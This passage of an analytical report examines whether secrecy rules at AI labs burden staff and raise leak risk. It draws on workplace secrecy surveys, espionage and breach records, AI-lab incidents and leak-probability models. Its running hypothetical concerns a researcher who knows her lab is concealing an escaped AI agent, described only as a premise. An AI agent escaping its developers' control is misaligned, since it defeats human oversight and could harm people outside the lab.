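Each extra point of stress went with 0.373 points less job satisfaction, so the 0.057-point difference in stress corresponds to about 0.02 points less satisfaction (0.057 × −0.373). Each extra point of meaning went with 0.655 points more satisfaction, so the 0.128-point difference in meaning corresponds to about 0.08 points more (0.128 × 0.655).

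The researchers repeated the analysis with more controls. The table shows the results, with the two paths worked out in the same way.

| What the analysis holds constant | Stress | Meaning | Satisfaction, through stress | Satisfaction, through meaning | Satisfaction, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | +0.057 | +0.128 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Also rank, tenure, age, gender and other job details | +0.063 | +0.073 | −0.02 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
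| Also satisfaction with managers and how ethical the workplace seems | +0.052 | +0.075 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

None of the totals differs reliably from zero, which is consistent with what Slepian told Columbia Business School: that neither stress nor meaning outweighs the other in its effect on job satisfaction. But the meaning path is two to four times as large as the stress path in every version of the analysis. The totals are close to zero partly because jobs that require secrecy also go with slightly lower satisfaction for reasons that neither path captures and that can't be identified from the survey.

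These differences are all very small. The 0.057-point difference in stress is the same as if one employee in 18 moved up one point on the five-point scale and nobody else changed. The drop in satisfaction through stress is equivalent to about one employee in 47 moving down a point. Other features of a job had much stronger links with stress. With basic job details held constant, supervisors had 0.229 points more stress than other employees, nearly four times the figure for secrecy. In the fullest analysis, being one point happier with one's immediate supervisor was associated with 0.129 points less stress, while secrecy was associated with 0.052 points more.

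Rank partly explains the link between secrecy and meaningful work. Managers and executives are more likely to have jobs that require secrecy, and they also find their work more meaningful. This is probably the main reason the figure for meaning falls by almost half, from 0.128 to 0.073, once the analysis includes job details. Other differences between jobs may explain some of the remaining link. For example, an analyst who works on national defence might find the job both meaningful and stressful because of its purpose, even if none of it were secret.

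The survey may also understate the effect of a serious secret, because its questions were about the requirements of the job, not about any particular secret. Many people in the comparison group must have kept quiet about personnel matters or budgets. Many in the secrecy group may have signed a form and forgotten it, and a forgotten agreement is unlikely to be much of a burden. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's *The Perceived Incidence of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2019), which draws on the same survey, 10.5% of employees said that their agency had asked them to sign an NDA, and another 19.1% were not sure. About half of those who had been asked could not remember whether the agreement preserved their right to blow the whistle.

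The sample also has gaps. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Merit Principles Survey 2016 Data and Methodology*, only 38.7% of the employees who received this version of the survey completed it, and the health department could not take part for technical reasons. The board sampled extra supervisors and executives, so it advises researchers to weight the answers. *Secrets at work* does not mention using weights, though two of its three analyses control for rank.

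One supplementary study repeated the federal comparison with employees from many industries, and again found more stress and more meaning in jobs that required secrecy. The other supported all six predictions it tested. Across the paper, the researchers found a direct link with stress in three of the five studies where they had predicted one, and a direct link with meaning in six of seven. They found more isolation, more status and both indirect effects wherever they had predicted them.

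### Sociable employees and stress

Slepian and colleagues also measured how much employees in the federal survey engaged socially at work. Among people whose jobs required secrecy, each extra point of social engagement was associated with 0.10 points less stress, while there was no detectable link among everyone else. Someone in a job requiring secrecy who was one standard deviation (0.63 points) more socially engaged than average would therefore score about 0.06 points lower on stress, a difference as large as the gap in stress between jobs with and without secrecy.

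This fits the idea that secrecy is stressful because it isolates people, and it suggests that socializing at work might help even if people can't discuss the secret. But it was another exploratory finding, and stress may make people withdraw from colleagues rather than the reverse. More sociable employees also found their work more meaningful, but that link was not detectably different in jobs that required secrecy.

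Two bachelor's theses from a University of Groningen project looked for similar links and found none. *The Influence of Relationship Quality at Work on the Association between Confidentiality* (Belger, 2026) surveyed 118 workers, nearly half of them in healthcare. Those with stricter confidentiality requirements were no more emotionally exhausted than the others, and good relationships with colleagues did not change this. *The effects of work-related secrets on emotional exhaustion and the moderating effect* (Peker, 2026) also found no link among its 120 participants.

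These results are weak evidence either way. A survey of 118 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 or more, and the raw correlation between secrecy and stress in the federal survey was far below that, at 0.009. The students also recruited through social media and personal contacts, and most participants had fairly strict confidentiality requirements, so there were few people with looser requirements to compare them with. But the theses are evidence against any claim that ordinary confidentiality wears most people out.

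### How far the findings apply to AI labs

Few participants worked in anything like an AI lab. Technology workers made up 3% of the sample in Study 1 and 9% in Study 3. More than two-thirds of the paper's 12,211 participants were federal employees who answered a survey in 2016. Lab researchers face more pressure from competitors than these employees do, and outsiders are far more curious about their work, which could matter.

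The studies probably also missed some of the people with the heaviest secrets. In the recall experiments, participants who could not give details had to describe the general topic of their secret. Someone under a very strict rule might instead have said that no secret came to mind, and the researchers excluded everyone who said that. In Study 3, this removed about a quarter of the people asked to recall an employer's secret.

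Everything in the paper is self-reported, including the job requirements. A person in a bad mood may rate a secret as both isolating and stressful, which would make the link between the two look stronger than it is. Study 1 measured isolation and stress a week apart, which only partly solves this problem.

The researchers did not ask participants in any of the studies whether they had told anyone their employer's secret or felt tempted to, which is the most important gap for a lab worried about leaks. They also did not test how the threat of punishment affects people, which they list as a question for future research. The paper supports the claim that secrecy rules burden people and shows that the burden is light for most of them, but it does not show whether the few who find it heavy are the ones who disclose secrets.

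### Secrets about danger or wrongdoing

The averages may not reflect how employees are affected by the secrets that worry outsiders most. Study 1 included a category for unethical practices and wrongdoing, but the published results pool all nine categories, and concealing a safety failure could affect an employee quite differently from concealing a launch date.

Keeping an employer's secret should be at least as isolating as keeping a personal one. Slepian told Columbia Business School that the effects remain after controlling for how upsetting a secret is, so even a harmless secret can isolate people, although some types may be worse than others. Earlier research that Slepian and colleagues cite found that people feel more shame about personal secrets they consider more immoral. People also think more often about secrets they are ashamed of. An employee who helped cause a safety failure,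 or who feels complicit in hiding it, might feel similar shame and think about the secret more often.

The benefit of status looks more fragile. The researchers measured meaning partly by asking whether keeping the secret "supports a mission that is important to me". Someone who joined a lab to make AI safe could say yes about a training method but no about a concealed accident. Knowledge of the accident would still be exclusive, but it would not be a reason for pride, so there would be less to offset the burden of keeping it secret. The federal survey gives this some indirect support. Employees who rated their workplace one point more ethical scored 0.20 points higher on meaning and 0.14 points lower on stress, both much larger differences than those for secrecy. However, those ratings concern the general culture of a workplace, not any particular secret.

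The reason for the secrecy may also matter. In the same interview, Slepian said that some of the harms appear when employees don't understand why they have to keep something secret. The paper leaves this for future study, so it is best read as an informed opinion. If he is right, a rule that seems to protect the lab from embarrassment would be harder to live with than one that keeps a dangerous method from criminals.

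Secrets about danger can also do harm that a survey of staff well-being would not measure. *Understanding the Link Between Burnout and Sub-Optimal Care* (Montgomery and Lainidi, 2022) reviews research on healthcare workers who keep quiet about problems. The research links their silence to concealed errors and less safe care, and Montgomery and Lainidi argue that silence also contributes to burnout. Much of the silence in hospitals comes from professional culture rather than written rules, so the comparison with an NDA is loose. But job satisfaction figures leave out both the patients who suffer from concealed errors and the people an escaped AI agent might harm.

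Finally, people may be more willing to reveal secrets that seem immoral. A review by Nguyen and Slepian notes that people occasionally reveal other people's secrets, and that how likely they are to do so depends partly on how immoral the secret seems. If the same is true of employers' secrets, Ines would be more likely to talk about the escaped agent than about an unreleased product, even if both were equally stressful to keep.

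## What insider-incident records show about why people disclose

Unlike the studies of people who keep secrets, records of insider incidents cover people who disclosed something or tried to, and describe their motives after the fact. They are the most direct evidence on why people disclose, but they omit most people who disclose and everyone who doesn't.

### How a case gets into the records

Suppose Ines, the hypothetical researcher, tells a journalist about the escaped AI agent. Before her leak can appear in a database, the lab has to notice it, trace it to her, and report it to someone outside, such as the police or its insurer, rather than just dismiss her. If the database relies on public sources, a court or a newspaper also has to name her. Cases drop out at every step, and probably not at random. A lab has more to gain from suing an engineer who took files to a rival than from a trial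 about an accident it had hidden.

The main collections draw on different sources. The CERT National Insider Threat Center, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, based its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) on more than 1,500 cases. The centre began with 150 case files from the US Secret Service and has since had help from prosecutors, investigators and convicted insiders. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools anonymised incidents from almost 100 contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, compiles its espionage cases mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts.

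In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) explains that several PERSEREC coders judged each offender's motives over the years, using a detailed codebook. If an offender had more than one motive, they ranked them. Herbig calls this ranking "necessarily a subjective judgment" because the coders worked from written sources and did not interview anyone. Evidence from the time of the crime is better than a later explanation, since spies tend to give flattering accounts of their motives after an arrest, but for some offenders the later explanation is the only evidence available.

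Suppose Ines had received a bad performance review shortly before she leaked. The review would be on file, and she would tell the court that she had acted to protect the public. A coder might record her motive as a grievance. PERSEREC's list of motives has no heading for conscience or for the strain of keeping a secret. The nearest to conscience is "divided loyalties", which means putting another country or cause before the United States. If Ines had also spent six months with nobody to talk to, the documents would probably not show it. So the fact that these records rarely mention the burden of secrecy is not evidence that it plays no part.

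### Why the records cannot show a cause

Incident databases leave out employees who didn't leak, so they can't show whether stress makes people more likely to leak. For example, a lab with 2,000 staff might catch ten leakers over several years and find that eight had been under heavy stress. If 1,600 of the 2,000 staff were under heavy stress, stress was no more common among the leakers than among staff overall. If only 400 were, 2% of stressed employees leaked, compared with 0.125% of the others, a sixteenfold difference. The ten leakers' files would look the same in both cases, so the lab would also need to know how many of the other 1,990 employees were under heavy stress.

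Investigators also look much harder at the lives of people they have caught than at the lives of those people's colleagues, so they find divorces, drinking and rows with managers that they would miss in a colleague. Some of the stress they find may even result from the offence, since passing on secrets is frightening.

Collecting more detail doesn't solve this. PERSEREC later widened its research from espionage to any deliberate, unauthorised removal of Defense Department material, classified or not. That study covered 83 cases and 392 variables. With almost five variables per case, some striking patterns will appear by chance. Comparing the people in these cases with similar employees who took nothing would be the natural way to identify those patterns.

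The records can show that some people disclose for a particular reason, and roughly how common that reason is among those who get caught. Estimating how much a grievance adds to the risk also requires data on people who did nothing wrong. Some surveys of how supported employees feel by their employer provide this.

### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

Herbig's study divides 209 Americans into three groups by when their offences began: 68 in 1947–1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 to 2015. Most were convicted of espionage or a related offence. The rest include people who defected, died or received immunity before trial, where the evidence against them was clear.

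The table shows each person's main motive, which may have been the only one. The last column adds up Herbig's counts of everyone who had the motive at all, so one person can be counted in several rows.

| Motive | Main motive, 1947–1979 | Main motive, 1980–1989 | Main motive, 1990–2015 | Any strength, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% | 136 people (65%) |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% | 65 (31%) |
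| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% | 59 (28%) |
| Ingratiation (pleasing or helping someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% | 40 (19%) |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% | 27 (13%) |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% | 25 (12%) |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% | 11 (5%) |

Disgruntlement is the motive that best fits the theory that secrecy rules cause disclosures. Herbig defines it as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually over treatment at work. It was the only motive for 11 of the 209 people and the main one for another 16 (together 13%), and a lesser one for 32 more.

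Herbig's summary can make disgruntlement look rarer than it was, because its figures for motives of any strength are percentages of all the motives recorded, and many people had several. In the most recent group, disgruntlement made up 15% of the motives, but 20 of the 67 people (30%) had it as a motive.

A lab can't treat 13% or 28% as the share of disclosures that lighter secrecy rules would prevent. Herbig counts a missed promotion as disgruntlement and doesn't separate grievances about secrecy from other grievances. The figures also come from people who mostly passed secrets to foreign governments, so grievances may be more common among people who talk to journalists.

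Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Disgruntlement as a main motive roughly doubled after the 1980s, but only from five people to ten. Prosecutors also began to charge more people with leaks, export violations and other offences. Classic espionage (passing controlled defence information to a foreign government) therefore fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78% in the most recent group. Herbig gives this shift as one reason divided loyalties became more common.

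PERSEREC also found reports of debt problems for 68 of the 209 people, and a conflict at work or with another person seems to have triggered the espionage in 16 cases. Both counts are probably too low because this information was often missing. Even complete counts would need to be compared with how common debt problems and conflicts are among people in similar jobs who never spied.

### How the study treats leakers

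Herbig counts leaking as one of five types of espionage, but only seven of the 209 people in the data are included for leaking. Herbig lists Edward Snowden as a leaker but leaves him out of the data because he has not stood trial. Five of the seven gave information to the press, a category in which Herbig includes a blogger and the website WikiLeaks. One gave it to lobbyists and one to a legal rights group.

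These seven are a tiny and unusual sample. Herbig reports estimates of hundreds of leaks from the US government every year, many started by the government itself. The Obama administration prosecuted about a dozen leakers, more than all its predecessors since 1945 combined. So who appears in the file depends heavily on whom prosecutors chose to charge.

The individual stories are more useful than the total. Shamai Leibowitz, a linguist working for the FBI, gave a blogger transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy. He thought Israel was going too far in its lobbying and feared it would attack Iran. He later told the judge that "idealism and misguided patriotism" had led him to a bad decision.

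Stephen Kim, an expert on North Korea, leaked to a Fox News reporter who told him he was brilliant. Kim told the FBI that the reporter had "exploited my vanity", and prosecutors also blamed his ego and his desire to get ahead. He signed a statement saying he was not a whistleblower. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, became a favourite source for reporters after a television interview about waterboarding, and seemed to enjoy the attention.

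None of these men appears to have leaked because he found his secrets too burdensome to keep. Kim's case suggests almost the opposite, that someone who enjoys the status a secret brings may want outsiders to notice it. Recognition was at least a minor motive for 18 of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, but for only two of the 68 in the earliest. Making secrecy less lonely would not obviously prevent leaks driven by that motive.

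### The critical path model

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Shaw and Sellers described a path they thought many past offenders had followed. A person joins the organisation with predispositions such as a drinking problem, poor social skills, contacts with an adversary or a history of breaking rules. Personal, professional or financial stress then puts pressure on these weaknesses. The person starts to behave in worrying ways, perhaps by arguing with colleagues or breaking security rules. The organisation either ignores the signs or cracks down so clumsily that it provokes the person further.

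In this model, risk rises as the factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show all of them, and that a good response can take someone off the path before any harm occurs.

The evidence for the model comes mainly from offenders, so it lacks a comparison group. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78% of insiders had at least one negative experience at work, such as a poor review or trouble with colleagues, before they contacted a foreign government. By the time they handed over any information, 92% had. Some of that increase is expected because there was more time for something to go wrong. Most loyal employees could probably also name a poor review or a difficult colleague, so 92% may not be unusual.

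Their claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts" is also much stronger than case files can support, and it fits leaks of conscience particularly badly. Two of their three main examples are Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks a huge store of classified documents, and Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Putting both on one path does little to explain why either acted. A lab that applied the model crudely might treat a researcher who argues with her manager about a safety test as a security risk, and so discourage reports that it needs.

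The model is more useful for understanding how employers make things worse. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage in a study of critical infrastructure systems. They also describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said security staff had motivated him by treating him rudely and humiliating him. This may be self-justification, since he said it after his employer caught him, but it is a good reason to handle investigations politely. In a later summary, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw still describes organisations' responses as often maladaptive.

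Shaw and Sellers do not give secrecy as an example of professional stress, but it could fit their model in two places. A strict rule might add to the stress Ines is already under, and it might keep her away from colleagues who could notice she was in trouble and calm her down. Shaw and Sellers cite research on insider attacks in the financial sector, where other people, most often coworkers, knew something specific about the plans in 31% of cases. If a compartment leaves Ines with hardly anyone to talk to at work, the lab may lose some chances to hear of a problem early.

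### Errors and misuse in company breaches

Breach statistics are a better guide to everyday disclosure than spy cases. Verizon examined more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, counting an incident as a breach only if data had definitely reached an unauthorised party. Insiders played a role in 12% of them, down from 18% a year earlier, according to the full version of Verizon's report, *2026 DBIR* (2026).

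Most of these insiders caused breaches by mistake. Verizon counted 1,750 breaches due to errors, such as sending data to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet, and 766 due to misuse of access. Errors account for about 8% of all breaches and misuse for about 3%, although the text of the full report gives slightly higher figures for both.

Misuse includes more than malice, and the most common motive was convenience, at 60%. Verizon's example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Financial gain accounted for 33%, and espionage and grudges for 4% each. If those percentages applied to all 766 cases, grudges would explain about 30 breaches out of more than 22,000. But Verizon may not know the motive in every case, since it could identify what kind of employee was responsible in only 89 of them.

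The trends are less reliable than the broad split between error and misuse. Errors caused 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, but employees probably didn't become three times as careful in two years. Verizon attributes some of the recent fall in misuse to changes in who contributes data and how well those contributors detect misuse. The share of breaches caused by error or misuse can also fall just because outside attacks have increased.

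These statistics also concern a different kind of secret. The error breaches involved personal data in 98% of cases, so a typical one resembles a misdirected medical letter more than a stolen training method. The statistics are very unlikely to include a researcher who tells a friend about a failed training run, because no forensics firm or insurer would hear of it.

Surveys of breach costs are even less useful for choosing secrecy rules. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. IBM sells security products, so it benefits when breaches look expensive, and Verizon has a similar interest. A lab also can't use an average for all breaches to work out how much it would lose from one insider's disclosure, or why that insider disclosed anything.

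### Incidents at AI labs

The clearest AI case with a court record is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence that he stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material in 2022 and 2023. While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

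Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August a judge overturned part of the verdict, acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding his conviction for theft. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing his conviction.

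This case shows how easily someone coding incident records could get a motive wrong. In October 2026, when the US government sanctioned Ding's company and four others, China Money Network still described him as convicted of economic espionage. Ding had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, saying he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. He may have said this out of patriotism, or because he thought it would help his application. His wish to build a business is much better documented.

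The table lists publicly documented incidents up to December 2026. It is too short and too selective to show how common each type is.

| Type | Date | What happened | Motive on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | March 2026 | A misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about an unannounced model, Mythos Preview | None, since the exposure was accidental | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |
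| Accident | March 2026 | Anthropic exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code | None, since the exposure was accidental | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |
| Leak or whistleblowing (disputed) | October 2026 | OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a case involving an outside recipient | No court finding | Nolan |
| Theft | 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding stole confidential AI material from Google | Trial evidence pointed to his plans for a company in China | China Money Network |
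| Alleged theft | Reported in 2026 | OpenAI accused a former employee of taking files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple, which denies the claim | None established | Tech Times UK |
| Suspected theft (unproven) | Reported in 2026 | Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device in an executive conference room | None established | Tucker |
| Contractor access | April 2026 | An unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access | None on record | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |

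The table lists almost no leaks, yet news stories about AI labs often quote unnamed employees. As long as those employees stay anonymous, nobody can record why they talked. Accidental exposures are much easier to document because outsiders can see the material. The two entries for Anthropic therefore don't show that it is more careless than its rivals.

### Which disclosures a lighter burden could affect

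A lighter secrecy burden would probably do little to prevent theft. Ding would have wanted to build a company even if Google had let him talk freely with all his colleagues. Someone who spies out of loyalty to another country would also still have that motive. There may be exceptions, because some of the spies Herbig studied had both a grievance and a desire for money, and a happier employee might have turned down the same offer.

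Most accidents would also happen if secrecy were less of a burden on staff. Nothing suggests that the strain of keeping secrets caused Anthropic's, and reducing it would not have limited what the company's contractor could access. Easing the burden is more likely to prevent breaches of convenience. An employee who emails files home to get work done probably finds the rule annoying rather than isolating, so an easier approved way to work from home would help more than emotional support.

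A lighter burden of secrecy is most likely to matter for leaks, although it would affect some leakers more than others. Someone who resents being shut out of discussions, or who has nobody to ask whether a worry is reasonable, might never go to a journalist if the rules allowed those conversations at work. Someone like Kim, who enjoyed a reporter's flattery, might respond better to recognition from his own employer. An employee who believes that people are in danger will want the lab to act, so being less lonely won't satisfy her. A rule that lets her raise the danger with someone who can fix it would ease her burden and might also remove her reason to leak.

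The burden of secrecy probably has the most effect on casual confidences to a partner or friend, which are also the disclosures that incident records capture worst. If a lab gave its staff more people to talk to, it might prevent many of these disclosures even if its recorded leaks didn't fall.

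## Estimating how much the burden adds to leak risk

No published study seems to have measured the burden of secrecy in a group of employees and then recorded which of them leaked. The closest research is on whether employees who feel badly treated are more likely to harm their employer. Its main measure is perceived organisational support, meaning how far employees believe their employer values them and cares about their well-being.

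A secrecy rule could lower perceived support. If Ines, the hypothetical researcher who knows about an escaped AI agent, isn't allowed to discuss it even with her own team, she may conclude that the lab doesn't trust her. But support and burden are different, since even a considerate employer can ask people to keep a secret that isolates them.

### Whether supported staff do less harm

Most insider-threat programmes restrict, monitor and punish. In a 2016 Carnegie Mellon University report, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues asked whether treating staff well could also prevent attacks. Their group later called this approach positive deterrence.

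The researchers began with three cases in which a disgruntled insider had deliberately harmed an employer. Using public sources, they scored each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, perceived support and connection with co-workers. The score for support was negative in all three cases, for engagement in two and for connection in one. All three scores tended to fall as the incidents went on.

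The finding about support means little, because the researchers chose cases of disgruntled insiders, and disgruntled people nearly always think badly of their employer. The finding about connection is more interesting, because if isolation drove people to attack, these insiders should have been cut off from their colleagues, and most were not. But three cases can't settle the matter, and someone can get on well with colleagues and still have nobody to talk to about a particular secret.

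The researchers then surveyed insider-threat specialists, one per organisation, from a group of about 100 member organisations, and got usable answers from 23. Each specialist estimated how often staff committed various kinds of computer theft and sabotage, and how well supported and fairly treated the typical employee felt. One extra point of support on a five-point scale went with a misbehaviour score 1.04 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 2.71. One extra point of fairness went with a score 0.35 points lower (0.12 to 0.78).

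Moore and colleagues call these results correlations, but the figures are slopes. A slope measures how much one variable changes with another, not how closely the two are related, so these figures don't establish that support is more tightly linked to misbehaviour than fairness is.

The study has bigger problems. The same person supplied both halves of each comparison, so a specialist who was fed up with an employer might have rated everything badly. Only 22% of the respondents answered every question, and the researchers used statistical methods to fill in the missing answers. The causation could also run the other way, since a company that suffers a lot of theft may start treating its staff with suspicion. The researchers acknowledge that they can't generalise from this sample or show a causal link. They also describe a better design, which would compare employees who had misbehaved with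 similar colleagues who had not, but they didn't attempt it because people rarely admit to misbehaving.

In their report's simulation of about 1,000 employees, a 50% improvement in satisfaction cuts insider incidents over 20 years from about six to three. The simulation assumes this effect rather than demonstrating it. Only dissatisfied employees can become attackers in the model, so making fewer people dissatisfied has to reduce attacks. Moore accepts in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* that the result "should not be surprising" in a linear model.

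The advice to use positive incentives has outpaced the evidence for it. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (Moore, Cassidy and colleagues, 2018) presented such incentives as missing from most organisations' defences, and the CERT centre recommended positive deterrence in its guide for employers the same year. The advice may still be good, since treating staff decently is worthwhile for other reasons, but nobody can use it to estimate how many leaks a lab would avoid.

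Research on ordinary misconduct suggests the same. A review by Nguyen, Allen and Parsons (2023), *Advancing an Organizational Health Perspective for Insider Threat Prevention and Management*, cites work by Kurtessis and colleagues that found less counterproductive behaviour at work among staff who felt supported. Such behaviour ranges from minor misconduct to sabotage, but minor misconduct is much more common, so it probably accounts for most of the link.

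A newer survey found no effect of support at all. Safa and Abroshan (2025), in *The Effect of Organizational Factors on the Mitigation of Information Security Insider Threats*, questioned 482 employees in the UK. People had more protective attitudes towards company information if they were satisfied with their jobs, felt secure in them, or felt attached or obliged to their employer. Security training and personal morals also went with better attitudes, but perceived support did not. (One sentence of the results says that job satisfaction was the factor that failed, but the abstract and the rest of the discussion point to support.)

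The questionnaire may explain the conflict with the Carnegie Mellon survey. The questionnaire's job satisfaction items asked whether the employer recognises people's efforts and respects them for their work, which is very close to perceived support. Because the analysis included both measures, an effect of support may have appeared as an effect of satisfaction. The outcome is also a weak measure of leaking, because an employee planning a leak would presumably still agree with statements such as "I do not abuse my legitimate access to systems". Average agreement with that statement was 4.48 out of 5.

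So people who feel supported are plausibly less likely to act against their employer, which also fits the critical path model. But none of these studies measured secrecy or counted leaks to outsiders.

### What people gain and lose by telling

The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses this idea and gives Edward Snowden as an example of someone who had a lot to lose but even more to gain.

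On this view, relief is a reward for telling, and it grows with the burden. But Ines could get that relief by telling her partner, at almost no risk, whereas she could lose her job for calling a journalist. Calling a journalist makes more sense for someone who wants the public to know.

This is a theory about incentives rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that no single leak rate will fit every secret a lab keeps.

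### A simple model of leaks

A model with a single leak rate is still useful for comparing rules. Suppose that N people know a secret, that each of them leaks it at an average rate of r times a year, and that the secret has to last t years. The expected number of leaks is N·r·t. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is exp(−N·r·t), so:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−N·r·t)

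Suppose 1,000 people at a hypothetical lab know a secret and r is 0.0005, or one leak per 2,000 people per year. The expected number of leaks is 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one is 39%. If only 200 people know the secret, the yearly chance falls to 9.5%. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is 92% with 1,000 people and 39% with 200.

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 divides N by five, so it reduces the risk unless r rises more than fivefold, from 0.0005 to above 0.0025. The same reasoning applies to any cut, so halving the number of people with access reduces the risk unless those who remain become more than twice as likely to leak.

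This break-even point assumes that the 200 people who keep access are typical of the original 1,000, which may not be true. If every leak had come from those 200 all along, their leak rate would already be 0.0025, and removing the other 800 would achieve nothing. This could happen with a core team that knows the details and talks to reporters. But the cut would reduce leaks more than the model predicts if most of the risk came from people on the edge of a project who felt little loyalty to it.

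The model also leaves out what happens to the 800 who lose access. Some may resent it and leak something else, which would not count as a leak of this secret. Leaks are not independent either, because a scandal or a round of layoffs can set off several at once. For the same average number of leaks, clustering makes a year with at least one leak less likely but raises the average number of leaks in such years.

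### Grimes's estimates of the leak rate

The formula is ordinary probability, but r is hard to estimate. Grimes made the best-known attempt in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that a vast conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed.

Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), with up to 30,000 people over six years
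- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, with up to 6,700 people over 25 years
- misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, with up to 500 people over six years

For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, then calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that. PRISM and Tuskegee both gave about 0.000004 leaks per person per year. The FBI case gave 0.000245, 60 times higher.

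The table applies these rates to the invented lab. It also includes the rate implied by the Carnegie Mellon simulation, about 0.3 incidents a year among 1,000 staff. That rate is also an assumption, and it covers theft and sabotage as well as leaks.

| Source of the rate | Leaks per person per year | Yearly chance, 1,000 people | Yearly chance, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes, PRISM and Tuskegee | 0.000004 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
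| Grimes, FBI laboratory | 0.000245 | 22% | 5% |
| Moore and colleagues, simulation | 0.0003 | 26% | 6% |
| Invented lab | 0.0005 | 39% | 9.5% |

The invented lab's rate is about twice Grimes's highest estimate and more than 100 times the lowest. This range is so wide that a lab could justify almost any policy by choosing its own r from it.

Grimes's formula also differs slightly from the simple one because it replaces N·r with 1 − (1 − r)^N, the chance that at least one person leaks in a year. That chance can't exceed 1, so a conspiracy of any size would take at least three years to reach a 95% risk of exposure. The difference hardly matters for small groups. For the invented lab, Grimes's formula gives yearly chances of 33% and 9.1% instead of 39% and 9.5%.

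Critics found a worse mistake in one graph, where the cumulative chance of exposure falls as the conspirators die (Robbins 2017, *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*). This is impossible, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the mistake by adding up the risk year by year, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected form. The error only arises when the number of people changes over time, so it doesn't affect the calculations above. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic objected that the rest of the model was a standard probability curve with unsupportable numbers in it.

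That objection is fair, and the numbers could be too low or too high. Grimes counted the whole staff of the NSA, though far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, the rate would be 100 times higher, at about 0.0004. But Grimes also used only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the ones that never did, and that leaving them out makes leaks look more common than they are. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but thinks the generous headcounts more than make up for it, though there is no way to check this.

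Hagen also argues that the three cases are too different to belong in one model. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly secret from other doctors. Hagen discusses a further objection from the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them. Hagen replies that they did at least work for the institutions concerned. Employees are the relevant group for a lab, since any employee with access can leak.

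The motives in these cases matter more for secrecy rules. Peter Buxtun went to the press about Tuskegee after managers failed to take his worries seriously. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI before the laboratory's failings became public. Both men seem to have acted because they thought people were being harmed and nobody in charge would listen. Their cases suggest that r depends on what the secret is and on how managers respond to complaints, but offer no evidence that the strain of keeping a secret raises r.

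Grimes's rates also cover only exposure to the public. Hagen notes that nobody knows how many secrets people tell partners and friends, because most of those secrets aren't passed on. A lab that counted every disclosure to someone without clearance would need a much higher r.

### How many leaks the burden might cause

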